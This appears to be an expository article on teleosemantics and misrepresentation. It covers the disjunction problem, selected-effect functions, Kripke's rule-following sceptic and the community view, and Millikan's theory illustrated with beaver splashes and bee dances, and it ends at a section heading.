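# Teleosemantics and misrepresentation: how a history of selection might fix what a state is about

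## Representation, function and error: the background to about 1980

Teleosemantics is a family of theories about how one thing, such as a pattern of nerve cell firing, can be about another, such as a cat in the garden. According to these theories, a state inside a creature is about whatever its history, usually of natural selection or learning, gave it the function of standing for. Philosophers took up the idea from the late 1970s onwards largely to explain error, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

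A person glimpses a small fox at dusk and thinks "cat". A pupil adds two numbers and writes down an unexpected total. A neural network trained to sort photographs classifies a wolf as a dog. Most people would call these mistakes, yet each answer also fits some other rule. The network's answer, for example, would be correct if its category had been "dog or wolf" all along. To explain why such an answer is a mistake and not the correct use of a different rule, teleosemantics appeals to the history of the state, while the main rival view appeals to what a community of speakers agrees to accept.

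### States that can be wrong

The *content* of a thought, sentence or picture is what it says or is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. For example, "Elvis Presley once visited Paris", from Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), is true if Elvis went there and false if he did not. The *vehicle* is the physical item that carries the content, such as sound waves when someone speaks the sentence, marks on paper when someone writes it, or some arrangement of neurones when someone believes it. Different vehicles can carry the same content, and a chemical analysis of the ink would not reveal what the written sentence is about. A state *misrepresents* when its content does not fit how things are.

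Whether a belief is true depends on its content as well as on the world. On a bright, cold morning, a belief that today is sunny is true, but a belief that today is hot is false. An account of what fixes a state's content is therefore also an account of when that state is in error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) treats the two as a single task.

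Many philosophers go further and hold that a state that could not be wrong would not represent anything. The belief that today is sunny fits some possible days and not others. If a state in someone's head counted as correct whatever the weather, there would be no more reason to think it was about sunshine than about rain, or about nothing. The requirement applies to kinds of state rather than to every belief. Nobody can be wrong in believing that seven is seven, but the idea of seven also occurs in beliefs that can be false, such as the belief that seven eggs are left.

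The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard illustration in *Meaning* (1957), where he contrasted two uses of the verb "mean". If a doctor says that a patient's spots mean measles, nobody can add that the patient doesn't have measles, because without measles, the spots would not have meant measles. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full can add that it isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell non-natural. Natural meaning is everywhere (smoke means fire, rings in a stump mean years of growth) and unmysterious, but it leaves no room for falsehood. Thoughts can be false, so they belong in the same category as the bell rings.

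Grice explained the bell's meaning through the intentions of the people who use it. Roughly, someone means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. This may be a good account of talk, but it takes intentions for granted, and intentions are themselves mental states with content. Papineau puts the difficulty as a regress. If sentences get their content from the thoughts of those who understand them, and thoughts get theirs from further thoughts that interpret them, we never explain where content comes from. Something must have content in its own right. The philosophers who took up the problem in the 1970s and 1980s also wanted a naturalistic explanation. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, held that such an explanation must at least give a condition under which one thing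 represents another, in terms that don't presuppose meaning, belief or intention.

### The small fox

Causation was the obvious candidate for what determines what a state represents. Resemblance, the older candidate, fails for reasons that Fodor lists. Resemblance runs both ways, so if a portrait represents a man because it resembles him, the man should also represent the portrait. Resemblance also cannot single out one individual. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began the modern discussion, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy, when it looks equally like both. It seems to be a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera.

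The simplest theory built on this idea is called the *crude causal theory*. On this theory, a type of mental state R represents that an F is present if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F. Thoughts of cats, for example, are about cats because cats cause them.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a woman called Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief she ordinarily forms when she sees cats. We would ordinarily say that she believes a cat is there and is wrong. The crude causal theory rules this out, because it ties the content of her state to all of its causes, and these include the small fox. The state therefore means something like "a cat or a small fox is present" rather than "a cat is present", which makes Joan's belief true. The same is true of every apparent error, because anything that triggers the state is thereby included in the conditions under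 which it is correct.

Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. It is now called the *disjunction problem*, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. Let R be any state that is meant to stand for a situation S, and let T be another situation that sometimes triggers R. A causal theorist takes R to represent whatever R correlates with best. But R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone, so by the theorist's own standard R represents "S or T", and the Rs that T triggers are correct.

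A theory cannot exclude foxes from what the thought "cat" is about just by counting only reliable causes. *Covariance II*, a chapter by the American philosopher Robert Cummins, points out that the link between foxes and the thought becomes reliable if the occasion is described in enough detail: at this distance, in this light, a fox of this size would trigger the thought every time. Some errors are reliable even without such detail. A person who has never learned to tell shrews from mice will take shrews for mice year after year, and a theory that counts only reliable causes would treat these mistakes as accurate thoughts about mice-or-shrews.

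A better idea is that a state stands for only what causes it in normal conditions. Stampe's example was a tree that adds one ring a year if the weather is normal. A drought may change the number of rings, and they then give the wrong age. Fodor replied that nothing about the tree justifies saying that the rings stand for years and treating the absence of drought as mere background. And even if normal rings stand for years, it does not follow that abnormal ones do. Perhaps rings made by a wood-boring insect stand for the insect.

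Two more of Fodor's examples show where the intuition about normal conditions comes from. The column in a thermometer follows the air temperature as long as there is a vacuum in the tube, and if the vacuum fails, everyone agrees that the thermometer misreads the temperature. A coin in someone's pocket also expands and shrinks with the air temperature as long as the owner's body temperature stays the same, but nobody thinks that a fever makes the coin misrepresent the air temperature. The physics of the two objects is similar, but only the thermometer is *for* measuring temperature.

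This appeal to purpose creates a problem for a naturalist. A thermometer has its purpose because people intended it to have one, and intentions are what the theory was meant to explain. Fodor concluded that a causal theory of this type would need purposes that nobody intended. He called this natural teleology and thought there were plausible cases of it.

By 1987 Fodor had replaced this solution with *asymmetric dependence*, which made no use of purpose. Shrews trigger the thought "mouse" only because mice do, but mice would still trigger it even if shrews did not. The thought's content is set by the link on which the other depends, so the thought is about mice. Cummins objected that the asymmetry appears only if one imagines the two links breaking in different ways. If looking like a mouse stopped triggering the thought, both links would fail. If a disfiguring disease changed how mice look,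 only shrews would still trigger it. Cummins conceded that this objection was not decisive, and asymmetric dependence remains a serious alternative. But it explains the difference between truth and error by a delicate comparison of imaginary situations. Biologists already distinguished between an organ's working and its failing to work, and the teleosemantic writers set out to use that distinction.

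### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, and a doctor can use either, but only pumping is the heart's function. Philosophers of biology wanted to know what makes the difference. In "Functions" (1973), Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with changing the direction of the whole debate, and describes much of what followed as refinement of Wright's idea.

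For teleosemantics, the important refinement to Wright's account concerns the word "because". Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that Wright had left the word unexplained and that natural selection could not explain it. An animal has a heart because it inherited a genetic plan for one, and the heart would have grown whether or not it was going to be of any use. Selection, Cummins wrote, "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". This is correct, but defenders of Wright's approach can accept it. They don't need to explain how a particular animal got its heart, only why hearts as a kind still exist, and selection explains that by trimming the set.

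The resulting notion is the *selected-effect function*, which is whatever earlier items of a kind did that explains why the kind was kept or copied. On Karen Neander's 1991 definition, the function of a bodily organ is to do what organs of that type did to help an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and which thereby caused selection of the genes for it. Every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped, but thumping is not a function of the heart because the noise did not help those animals survive. Functions can also be lost. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs evolved for flight, but no one wants to say that every penguin's flippers are failing to fly, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection.

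A selected-effect theorist can claim to describe what functions are without claiming to report what people mean by the word. Critics have argued that "function" cannot *mean* anything about selection, because William Harvey and others talked sensibly about the function of the heart long before Darwin. They may be right about the meaning, but people also recognised water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and they may have recognised functions in the same way, without knowing about selection.

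These functions are useful for explaining error because an item can have a function that it is unable to perform. The pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. If damage stops the secretion, the gland's function has not changed, because the gland still belongs to a kind that selection kept for secreting melatonin. The injury does not alter that history, so the gland is malfunctioning.

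Cummins's own account defines a part's function as its contribution to whatever capacity of a complicated system is being explained. An investigator explains the capacity by breaking it down into simpler things that the parts can do, much as one explains an assembly line by describing the job at each station. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. Cummins allowed that it would not even sound odd to call the heart a noise-maker relative to some psychological account in which a steady thump played a role. His definition makes no reference to history, which suits much of physiology. On his view, wings would still be for flying even if flying no longer did pigeons any good.

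This *causal-role function* leaves much less room for malfunction. Cummins wrote that if the function of something in a system is to pump, "then it must be capable of pumping". On this view, a heart that can no longer pump has not malfunctioned, because pumping is no longer its function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, insisted that on her own version of the historical notion, items are not always capable of performing their functions. Joan's case raises the same problem for causal roles. Her state's present powers include being set off by small foxes in bad light, and nothing in those powers distinguishes the foxes from the cats. Some defenders of causal roles reply that biology can do without a natural notion of malfunction, and others define abnormal functioning as whatever is statistically unusual. The statistical reply fits badly with a stock case that Papineau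 repeats, in which nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg even though fertilisation is their function.

Selected-effect functions thus gave philosophers of mind the kind of distinction they were looking for, from a science that does not use the notion of meaning. Teleosemantic theories share the proposal that false representation is related to content as malfunction is related to function. In a later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neander found the two ideas already paired in the study of brain damage, where researchers use "a notion of malfunction-permitting function and a notion of error-permitting representation". If the function of Joan's state is to occur when cats are present, then its content concerns cats, and any occurrence caused by a fox is an error, however often it happens. A function in this sense is a fact about history and does not prescribe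 anything, and there is a further dispute about whether it is normative enough to make an answer *wrong*.

The word "malfunction" needs some care in this analogy, because Joan's eyes and brain may be working perfectly and the dusk alone may cause her error. Fodor noticed a related difficulty. If a belief can be false only when the mechanism that produced it is working abnormally, then every belief produced by a mechanism in good order must be true, which is implausible. But the teleosemantic account of error requires only that a function goes unperformed, and a thing can fail to perform its function without being broken, as most sperm do, because its surroundings are unsuitable.

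## Kripke's sceptic and the appeal to the community, from 1982

Joan's thought when she saw the fox fitted "cat or small fox" as well as "cat". In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty about simple arithmetic in a short book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The book also contains the best-known version of the community view, on which a speaker's answers count as right or wrong only by comparison with what the speaker's community accepts. Kripke drew both the puzzle and the answer from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, but Frances points out in *Saul Kripke* that he presented the argument without endorsing it. He was setting out "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

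### 125 or 5

Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Nobody has done more than finitely many sums, so everyone has some such limit.) A teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that she has made a mistake, because by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, *quus*. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes out the definition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
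- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has done so far has the same answer under plus and quus. If she meant quus, the answer consistent with her past use is 5.

Kripke agreed that the suggestion is wild. But it is not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about her ought to make it false. The sceptic lets her look for this fact with a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her past behaviour and states of mind. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, infers that the puzzle is about whether such a fact exists, not whether she can know it. If someone who knew everything about her could not find what made "plus" mean plus, no such fact existed. The same would hold for what she means today and for everyone else's words, and then "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air", as Kripke put it. The argument would also apply to thoughts, since an intention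 to add has content too.

Her past answers cannot settle which operation she meant, because any finite list of answers fits infinitely many. She may protest that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of answers. She was taught to add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y more, pushing the two heaps together and counting the lot. Kripke's sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, which is to count in the usual way unless one of the original heaps held 57 marbles or more, and in that case to say 5. She can explain "count" in other words, but she has also used those words only finitely often. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, notes that even telling herself that 57 and 68 were no exception would not have helped, because the sceptic can give a deviant reading of "exception".

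A mental image does not fix what a word means either. Fowke (2009), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought*, gives the example of someone who learned the word "green" by picturing a green patch and resolving to apply the word to anything of the same colour. The picture does not determine what counts as "the same colour", so the sceptic can reinterpret that phrase just as he reinterpreted "plus". If the woman had a special feeling whenever she added, it would not determine what she should answer for 68 plus 57 either. Images, feelings and instructions can all be interpreted in more than one way.

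One possible reply to the sceptic is that we mean plus because it is the simpler operation. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas following quus is doing something different, so quus is a less eligible thing to intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives two reasons for doubt. It is not obvious that some mathematical functions are more natural than others in the sense that some physical properties are. And people generally know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it by comparing hypotheses.

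### What a speaker would say

The answers a speaker has given are a small part of those she would give if asked. Her tendency to give certain answers when asked is a *disposition*, like the tendency of a brittle glass to break when struck. On the simplest dispositional theory, a speaker means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. Boghossian points out that causal theories of content are also dispositional, since they explain what "horse" means by what a person is disposed to apply it to. Kripke's three objections to dispositional theories therefore also bear on the crude causal theory and its successors.

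His first objection is that dispositions are finite. The woman has no disposition to give the sum of two numbers so long that she would die before reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for such numbers, and everything she is disposed to say will then fit both operations. Blackburn replied that a glass is brittle with respect to rocks near Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, the answer she would accept for a huge sum is the one she would reach by repeating often enough the procedures she uses for small ones.

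In 1989 Boghossian also thought that Kripke had not proved his point. Physicists state laws for ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. But some idealisations are plainly unfair. We can't say that a tortoise is able to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. By 2015, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Boghossian had concluded that dispositions cannot exclude a quus that diverges from plus only at inaccessible numbers. The comparison with the glass does seem to break down, though only for numbers that no one will ever encounter. The glass would still be the same sort of glass near Alpha Centauri, but a person who could handle any number might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she has the potential to do so now.

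Kripke's second objection concerns errors with ordinary numbers. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he is adding badly, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he is correctly computing another function, which resembles addition without carrying. This is the disjunction problem in arithmetical form. Blackburn illustrates it with two physically identical calculators, one designed to add but wrongly wired, the other designed to compute exactly what the first one computes. Only the first makes mistakes, and the difference between them lies outside the machines.

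Blackburn did not think this fatal, because people have more dispositions than a table of answers records. The pupil may be disposed to take back his answer of 28 when he lays out two rows of nineteen counters. Someone who has grasped a deviant rule may also reveal it before reaching the cases where it differs from the normal one. A bricklayer who is told to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and who takes this to mean "two at a time up to 1,000, then four", may object at once that he cannot carry four. These wider dispositions rule out many deviant interpretations, but they do not help with mistakes that a person would stand by after every check available to him.

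The third objection is that a speaker's dispositions concern what she will say, not what she *should* say given what she means. If she means addition and intends to keep to it, she should answer 125, even if tiredness disposes her to answer 115. On a strong reading of this "should", meaning something by a word places the speaker under an obligation, but many philosophers deny that it does. On Boghossian's weaker reading, a meaningful word has conditions of correct use, so whatever gives the word its meaning must also determine which uses are correct. The third objection is then hard to separate from the second, and a theory that could identify a speaker's errors would largely answer both.

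### Ideal conditions

An obvious repair is to count only the dispositions that a speaker displays under ideal conditions. The theorist must describe these conditions in a way that excludes error but doesn't mention meaning, belief or intention, which the theory is supposed to explain. It would be circular, for example, to describe them as conditions in which the speaker has everything she needs to carry out her intention to add.

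Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that a speaker means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to reply with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals would. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed speaker who nearly always gives the sum might still mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly. Warren can fairly reply that this begs the question, because on his theory meaning addition consists in having the disposition. The pupil who forgets to carry is a more awkward case for Warren, because he may be sober and rested and still answer wrongly every time.

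Boghossian has a more general argument, based on how beliefs depend on one another. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, and thinks "magpie". He may do so because he believes that magpies look like that, that the only birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Almost any background belief could produce the error in combination with others. To describe conditions that exclude all such errors, the theorist would have to identify which states are the misleading beliefs, and so would already need a theory of what makes a state a belief with a given content.

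Boghossian also aimed this argument at teleological theories, in particular those on which a thought means whatever triggers it when the thinker's cognitive mechanisms are working as evolution designed them to. The argument is strong against theories of that form, since Neil, like Joan, may have nothing wrong with his eyes or brain. Boghossian declined to say whether Millikan's theory has that form, and he allowed that "proper functioning", if one could specify it without circularity, might supply a genuine standard for how a person ought to respond. A teleosemantic theory can use that standard and avoid the magpie argument only if it drops the assumption, which Fodor had already criticised, that sound mechanisms produce only true beliefs.

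### The community view

Kripke's proposal, made on Wittgenstein's behalf, starts by conceding the sceptic's main claim that no fact about a speaker, taken alone, makes it true that she means plus and not quus. He called this a *sceptical solution*, after David Hume's treatment of causation, because it accepts the sceptic's argument and tries to show that we can still talk about meaning in the ordinary way.

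The next step is to ask when people are entitled to say "she means plus" and what use saying it is to them, instead of what would make it true. Philosophers call the circumstances that entitle someone to make a statement its *assertibility conditions*. Kripke thought that, if we consider a person in isolation, the statement that she has answered wrongly has no assertibility conditions. She gives the answer that strikes her as right, and neither she nor anyone else can find in her an earlier intention that settles whether it is right.

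Other people change this, because they have inclinations of their own to compare with hers. A teacher judges that a child means addition by "plus" when the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough, especially in easy cases, and when the wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure. The teacher corrects the slips and eventually accepts the child as someone who can add. This label is useful because people rely on each other's answers. A customer who asks for five apples relies on the grocer to count as she does, and people stop relying on someone whose answers are bizarre. On Kripke's account, we say that we all grasp the same operation because we agree about sums, which reverses the usual explanation that we agree because we all grasp it.

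Suppose a pupil answers 5 to 68 + 57. If he has done well so far and withdraws the answer when the teacher questions it, everyone will call it a mistake, though an odd one. If he insists that 5 fits the way he has always added, and gives 5 for other large sums, the teacher may conclude that he never learned to add, or that he once meant addition but no longer does.

The pupil who never carries says 28 for 19 + 19 and 32 for 27 + 15. His answers differ systematically from everyone else's, though most of his procedure is the same. If he accepts counting with counters as a check and tries to do better, the class will treat him as adding badly. If he rejects every correction, they will stop saying that he is adding, and once they can predict his answers they may credit him with a rule of his own. This is a plausible description of what teachers do, and it implies that no hidden fact about the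 pupil decides between the two verdicts. Where his responses to correction are mixed, there may be no verdict.

Now let a whole community say 5. If its members have always answered this way and teach their children to, a visitor would translate their word as "quus", and nobody would be in error. The hard case is a community that added as we do until yesterday and says 5 this morning, all except one woman who says 125. Her neighbours will correct her. Blackburn insists that this does not make her wrong, any more than it would make her wrong about the sun's shining. Crispin Wright had accepted the opposite consequence in a book of 1980, in a sentence that Boghossian quotes: "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". (Philosophers argue over the same case with moral words, where a community's being wrong is much easier to imagine.)

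### Objections and replies

Blackburn's main objection is that the sceptic's argument against the individual also works against the community. A community, too, has done only finitely many sums and has only finitely many dispositions. Its members may all have understood "plus" differently and merely happened to agree so far. He suggests that they are related to one another as a single person's successive moments are. If they can answer the sceptic by saying that they simply regard each other as following one rule, a solitary person can say the same about herself yesterday and today. Wright (1984) conceded much of this. In his view, a community could support a "thinner" notion of correctness, but it fared no better than the private speaker with objective meaning.

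Boghossian adds the problem of shared error. On a dark night he might take a horsey-looking cow for a horse, and so might 17,000 people like him, because people with similar eyesight make similar mistakes in bad light. If "horse" correctly applies to whatever the community is disposed to call a horse, it means "horse, or cow on a dark night". This is the problem of Joan's fox again, now for a whole community. The theorist could count only the community's better dispositions, but then there is no obvious reason not to do the same for an individual's.

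In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, McDowell (1984) raises a more basic problem than either case. We ordinarily think that whether a word applies to a new object is settled before anyone gives a verdict. Wright's version of the community view denies this, and McDowell argues that it thereby gives up the ordinary idea of objectivity. As Marie McGinn summarises the objection, letting the community's responses determine what is correct destroys the idea of meaning something by a word.

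The best reply is that these arguments attack a theory Kripke did not hold. He warned readers that he was not defining the value of 68 plus 57 as whatever nearly everyone would say. That definition would state a truth condition, and he thought it would face some of the objections he had raised against appeals to individual dispositions. Martin Kusch defended Kripke's position in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kusch takes the sceptic to be asking for a mental state that guides a speaker's use of a word and that she can cite to justify her answer. On his defence, the community's agreement does not replace that state. Groups lack it just as individuals do, but people can still credit one another with meaning plus.

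This reply handles the case of the dark night well. People take back judgements as well as making them, and villagers who find a cow in the field the next morning are entitled to say that they were wrong. The reply also helps with the woman who says 125. As Boghossian acknowledges, the sceptical argument does not affect the facts of arithmetic, so 125 remains the sum whatever her neighbours say. Whether others may say that she means addition does depend on her neighbours. McDowell could still press his point, because her sentence is true only if it is about that sum, and on this reply no fact about her makes it so.

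However, if the view replaces truth conditions with a description of when people in fact say that someone means plus, it cannot establish that a solitary speaker could never mean anything. Boghossian also argues that the description is inaccurate. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum in reply to most questions so far, and this condition concerns only Jones. A judge who knew that she was drunk or senile would not require Jones to agree with her. A defender can reply that someone has to apply the condition, and that it becomes a real check on Jones when someone else does. But Jones can check yesterday's sums himself and find a mistake, so the reply does not show that a second person is necessary.

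It may also be incoherent to deny that there are facts about meaning. A sentence's truth depends on what it means, so if no facts settle meaning, none settle truth. Yet the denial itself seems to rely on a notion of factual truth. Some defenders therefore give up the denial. George Wilson, for example, thinks the sceptic refuted only one account of facts about meaning, on which a speaker first singles out a property and then ties a word to it.

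### Wittgenstein's own text

It is doubtful that Wittgenstein held the view Kripke attributed to him. In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein does state the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because one can make any course of action accord with the rule. But in the same section he describes a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an interpretation", and McDowell takes him to be exposing a misunderstanding rather than accepting a sceptical result. Blackburn adds that Wittgenstein saw no difference between asserting something and calling it a fact, so he had no reason to deny that there are facts about meaning.

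Wittgenstein went on to say that following a rule is a practice, and that nobody can follow a rule privately. Malcolm, in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, describes two camps. One takes Wittgenstein to mean that rules presuppose a human community that agrees about how to follow them. The other regards this as a caricature, and holds that the practice Wittgenstein had in mind need not be social.

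Blackburn tests the social reading with an example from Michael Dummett. A man who has lived alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn, without which he fails. Kripke allowed that we can call such a man a rule-follower, but said that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. Blackburn replies that we also use our own criteria when we judge that the island has a tree on it, and the tree does not depend on us. The islander has a technique, it sometimes goes wrong, and he can tell when it has. If that is enough for a mistake, the standard he falls short of must come from something other than a community's agreement. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan looked for that standard in the history of natural selection.

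## Millikan's theory of 1984: content from the use a message was selected for

In 1990, the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan applied to Kripke's puzzle a theory she had already set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and, more briefly, in "Biosemantics" (1989). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the 1984 book as the first full formulation of teleosemantics. On this theory, a representation is a message that one system makes and another uses. Its content depends on how the world had to be for earlier messages of the same family to have the effects that kept both systems in existence. Many of Millikan's examples are animal signals, whose content can't be explained by speakers' intentions or by a community correcting its members.

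### Proper functions and Normal conditions

Millikan's version of the selected-effect function is the *proper function*, where "proper" has the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "own". (A new item can also derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, which becomes important in her answer to Kripke.)

In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan applies the notion of proper function to much more than bodily organs. A tool has a proper function if people copied it from earlier tools because those tools worked. Habits learned by trial and error and words passed from one generation to the next also have proper functions. Millikan used to call these functions "biological", but in *The Language–Thought Partnership* she reports that the label misled people into thinking that she was analysing how biologists use the word "function" and that she traced every function to the selection of genes.

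Other things besides sperm usually fail to perform their function. The colouring of many small animals has the function of hiding them from predators, but predators eat most of them anyway. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. The reflex only needs to have worked often enough to affect which animals left descendants.

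A *Normal explanation* describes how a mechanism performed its function on the past occasions that led selection to preserve it. The circumstances in that explanation are the mechanism's *Normal conditions*. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" because these conditions need not be usual. For example, the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for sperm, although most sperm never reach one.

### From function to content

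Each representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. These may be two animals or parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Selection or learning must have fitted them to each other, so that each can normally do its job only if the other does.

A signal also belongs to a family of possible signals that differ in certain respects. A *mapping rule* pairs each member of the family with a possible state of the world. The rule describes a correspondence that held on past occasions and helps explain why the consumers succeeded; the animals do not follow it as an instruction. Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret every instruction the woman gave herself, but a mapping rule does not depend on anyone's interpreting it.

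To find a signal's content, then, one would proceed as follows:

1. Identify the consumer and the function of its response.
2. Look at the past occasions on which consumers performed that function and thereby helped to keep the signalling system in existence.
3. Find the one mapping rule that figures in the explanation of most of those successes.
4. Apply the rule to the present signal. The state of the world it gives is the signal's content, and the signal is false if that state does not obtain.

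The third step is needed because, as Justine Kingsbury pointed out in 2006, a false belief can help to satisfy someone's desires by accident. Someone who wrongly expects rain may take an umbrella and find that it protects them from something else. If a belief's content were whatever made it useful on that occasion, this belief would not be about rain. Millikan's theory instead bases a belief's content on an explanation that covers most of the past successes of the systems that produce and use beliefs.

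### The beaver and the bee

A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The diving beavers are the consumers of the signal, and the function of their response is to escape harm. In the past, diving helped when there was danger nearby and otherwise only wasted energy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the example, the complete signal is a splash at a certain place and time, and it means that there is danger at that place and time. A splash an hour later or at another pond means that there is danger at that later time or other place, so the family of signals is large even though the splashes sound much the same.

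The honeybee's dance has a richer mapping rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb, repeatedly waggling as it runs forward in a straight line. The angle between this *waggle run* and the vertical matches the angle between the direction of the food and the direction of the sun. The duration of the run corresponds to the distance. If angles and compass bearings are both measured clockwise, the rule has this form:

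- bearing of the nectar = bearing of the sun + angle of the run from the vertical;
- distance to the nectar = duration of the run × a fixed rate.

Suppose each second of the bee's run stands for 1,000 metres, a figure invented for easy arithmetic. The sun is at a bearing of 150 degrees, and the bee runs at 40 degrees clockwise from the vertical for 1.5 seconds. The dance then means that there is nectar 1,500 metres from the hive at a bearing of 190 degrees, just west of due south. If the run were 10 degrees further clockwise and lasted 2 seconds, the nectar would have to be 2,000 metres away at 200 degrees for the dance to be true.

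Suppose there is nothing at the spot 1,500 metres away, but the bees that follow the first dance come across nectar after 900 metres. The colony gets its food, but the dance was false. In *A Bet With Peacocke* (1995), Millikan adds odder accidents, in which a strong wind blows the bees off course and onto a patch of flowers, or the owner of a bee trap at the indicated spot carries them to a good site. Even if some ancestral bees found nectar in such ways, the content of the dance would be the same, because these accidents do not explain most past successes. In most cases, the followers found nectar because it was at the location given by the mapping rule.

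A true dance can also fail to get any bees fed, for instance if bee-eating birds are waiting on the route. The bees also need moderate weather, breathable air and a sun that is not in eclipse. These are all Normal conditions for the dance's success, so one might ask why the dance doesn't also mean that the weather is moderate. Millikan answers that the dancers have no systematic way to vary their dances with the weather, and the followers have no way to use such variation. Some of her interpreters more simply exclude any condition that normally holds whether or not the signal occurs. Either answer deals with the weather and the air, though critics of her account of the frog argue that the contents it assigns are still too specific.

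The dance can mean something even though the dancer lacks the kind of intention Grice required. Millikan thinks that dancing bees apparently don't understand their own dances. A dancer returns to the nectar by the roundabout route on which it first found it, while the other bees fly there directly. If Millikan is right that the dance still has content, it provides the starting point that Papineau's regress seemed to call for, because that content doesn't come from anyone's thoughts about the dance.

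### A signal that is usually false

Beavers are nervous animals, and a floating log may set off a splash as easily as a wolf. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only 1 splash in 20 occurs when there is danger. Suppose also that a beaver loses 1 unit of whatever helps it survive and reproduce each time it dives, and 100 units if it is caught, which always happens when it ignores a splash and there is danger. It then loses an average of 100 ÷ 20 = 5 units by ignoring a splash, compared with 1 by diving. It would do worse by diving only if real dangers were rarer than 1 in 100 splashes.

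So selection would keep the splash and the dive even though 19 out of 20 splashes are false. It might even favor them over a more careful arrangement. Beavers that gave only 3 false alarms in the same period but missed half of the real dangers would lose, on average, 3.5 units by diving and 50 by being caught, or 53.5 in all. Millikan makes the general point in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that selection keeps mechanisms because they work better than their competitors, not because they always work.

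The splash still means danger, because the dives that followed the 19 false alarms contributed nothing to the system's survival. Only the remaining dive helped, and it did so because there was danger. Millikan's theory differs most clearly here from theories that count what usually happens. A splash correlates much better with "danger or a floating log" than with danger, so a theory based on correlation would make nearly all of the false alarms true. Warren's proposal about stable dispositions would give a similar result if applied to beavers. *Meaning Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Houston, makes the same point about bees. Even if the nectar were usually somewhere else, we could still work out the code from what the dance has the function of helping other bees do.

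A signal can be only so unreliable and still be selected for. If danger were no more likely after a splash than at any other time, diving in response to splashes would be no better than diving at random, and the splash would not explain any animal's survival. Millikan therefore requires that producers have had a systematic way of matching signals to the world that worked under at least some conditions.

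How often a signal needs to be true also depends on what its consumers stand to gain. Millikan treats speakers as producers and hearers as consumers, and the function of ordinary statements is to give hearers true beliefs. Children could not learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. But nobody has to enforce a rule of truthfulness. Hearers keep believing what they hear because doing so is useful often enough, and speakers keep making statements because hearers believe them often enough. Millikan concludes that language has no rules, just as peacocks' displays have none. Language does have standards, but they are like the standard a mouse's colouring fails to meet when an owl sees the mouse.

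Millikan therefore relates agreement to correctness quite differently from Kripke. In her account, people's cooperation helps to explain why a form of words survives, and so what its function is, but listeners' acceptance of a particular statement does not make it correct. A critic could still say that a mouse's failure to be hidden is a poor model for a person's getting a sum wrong.

### Descriptions, directions and signals that are both

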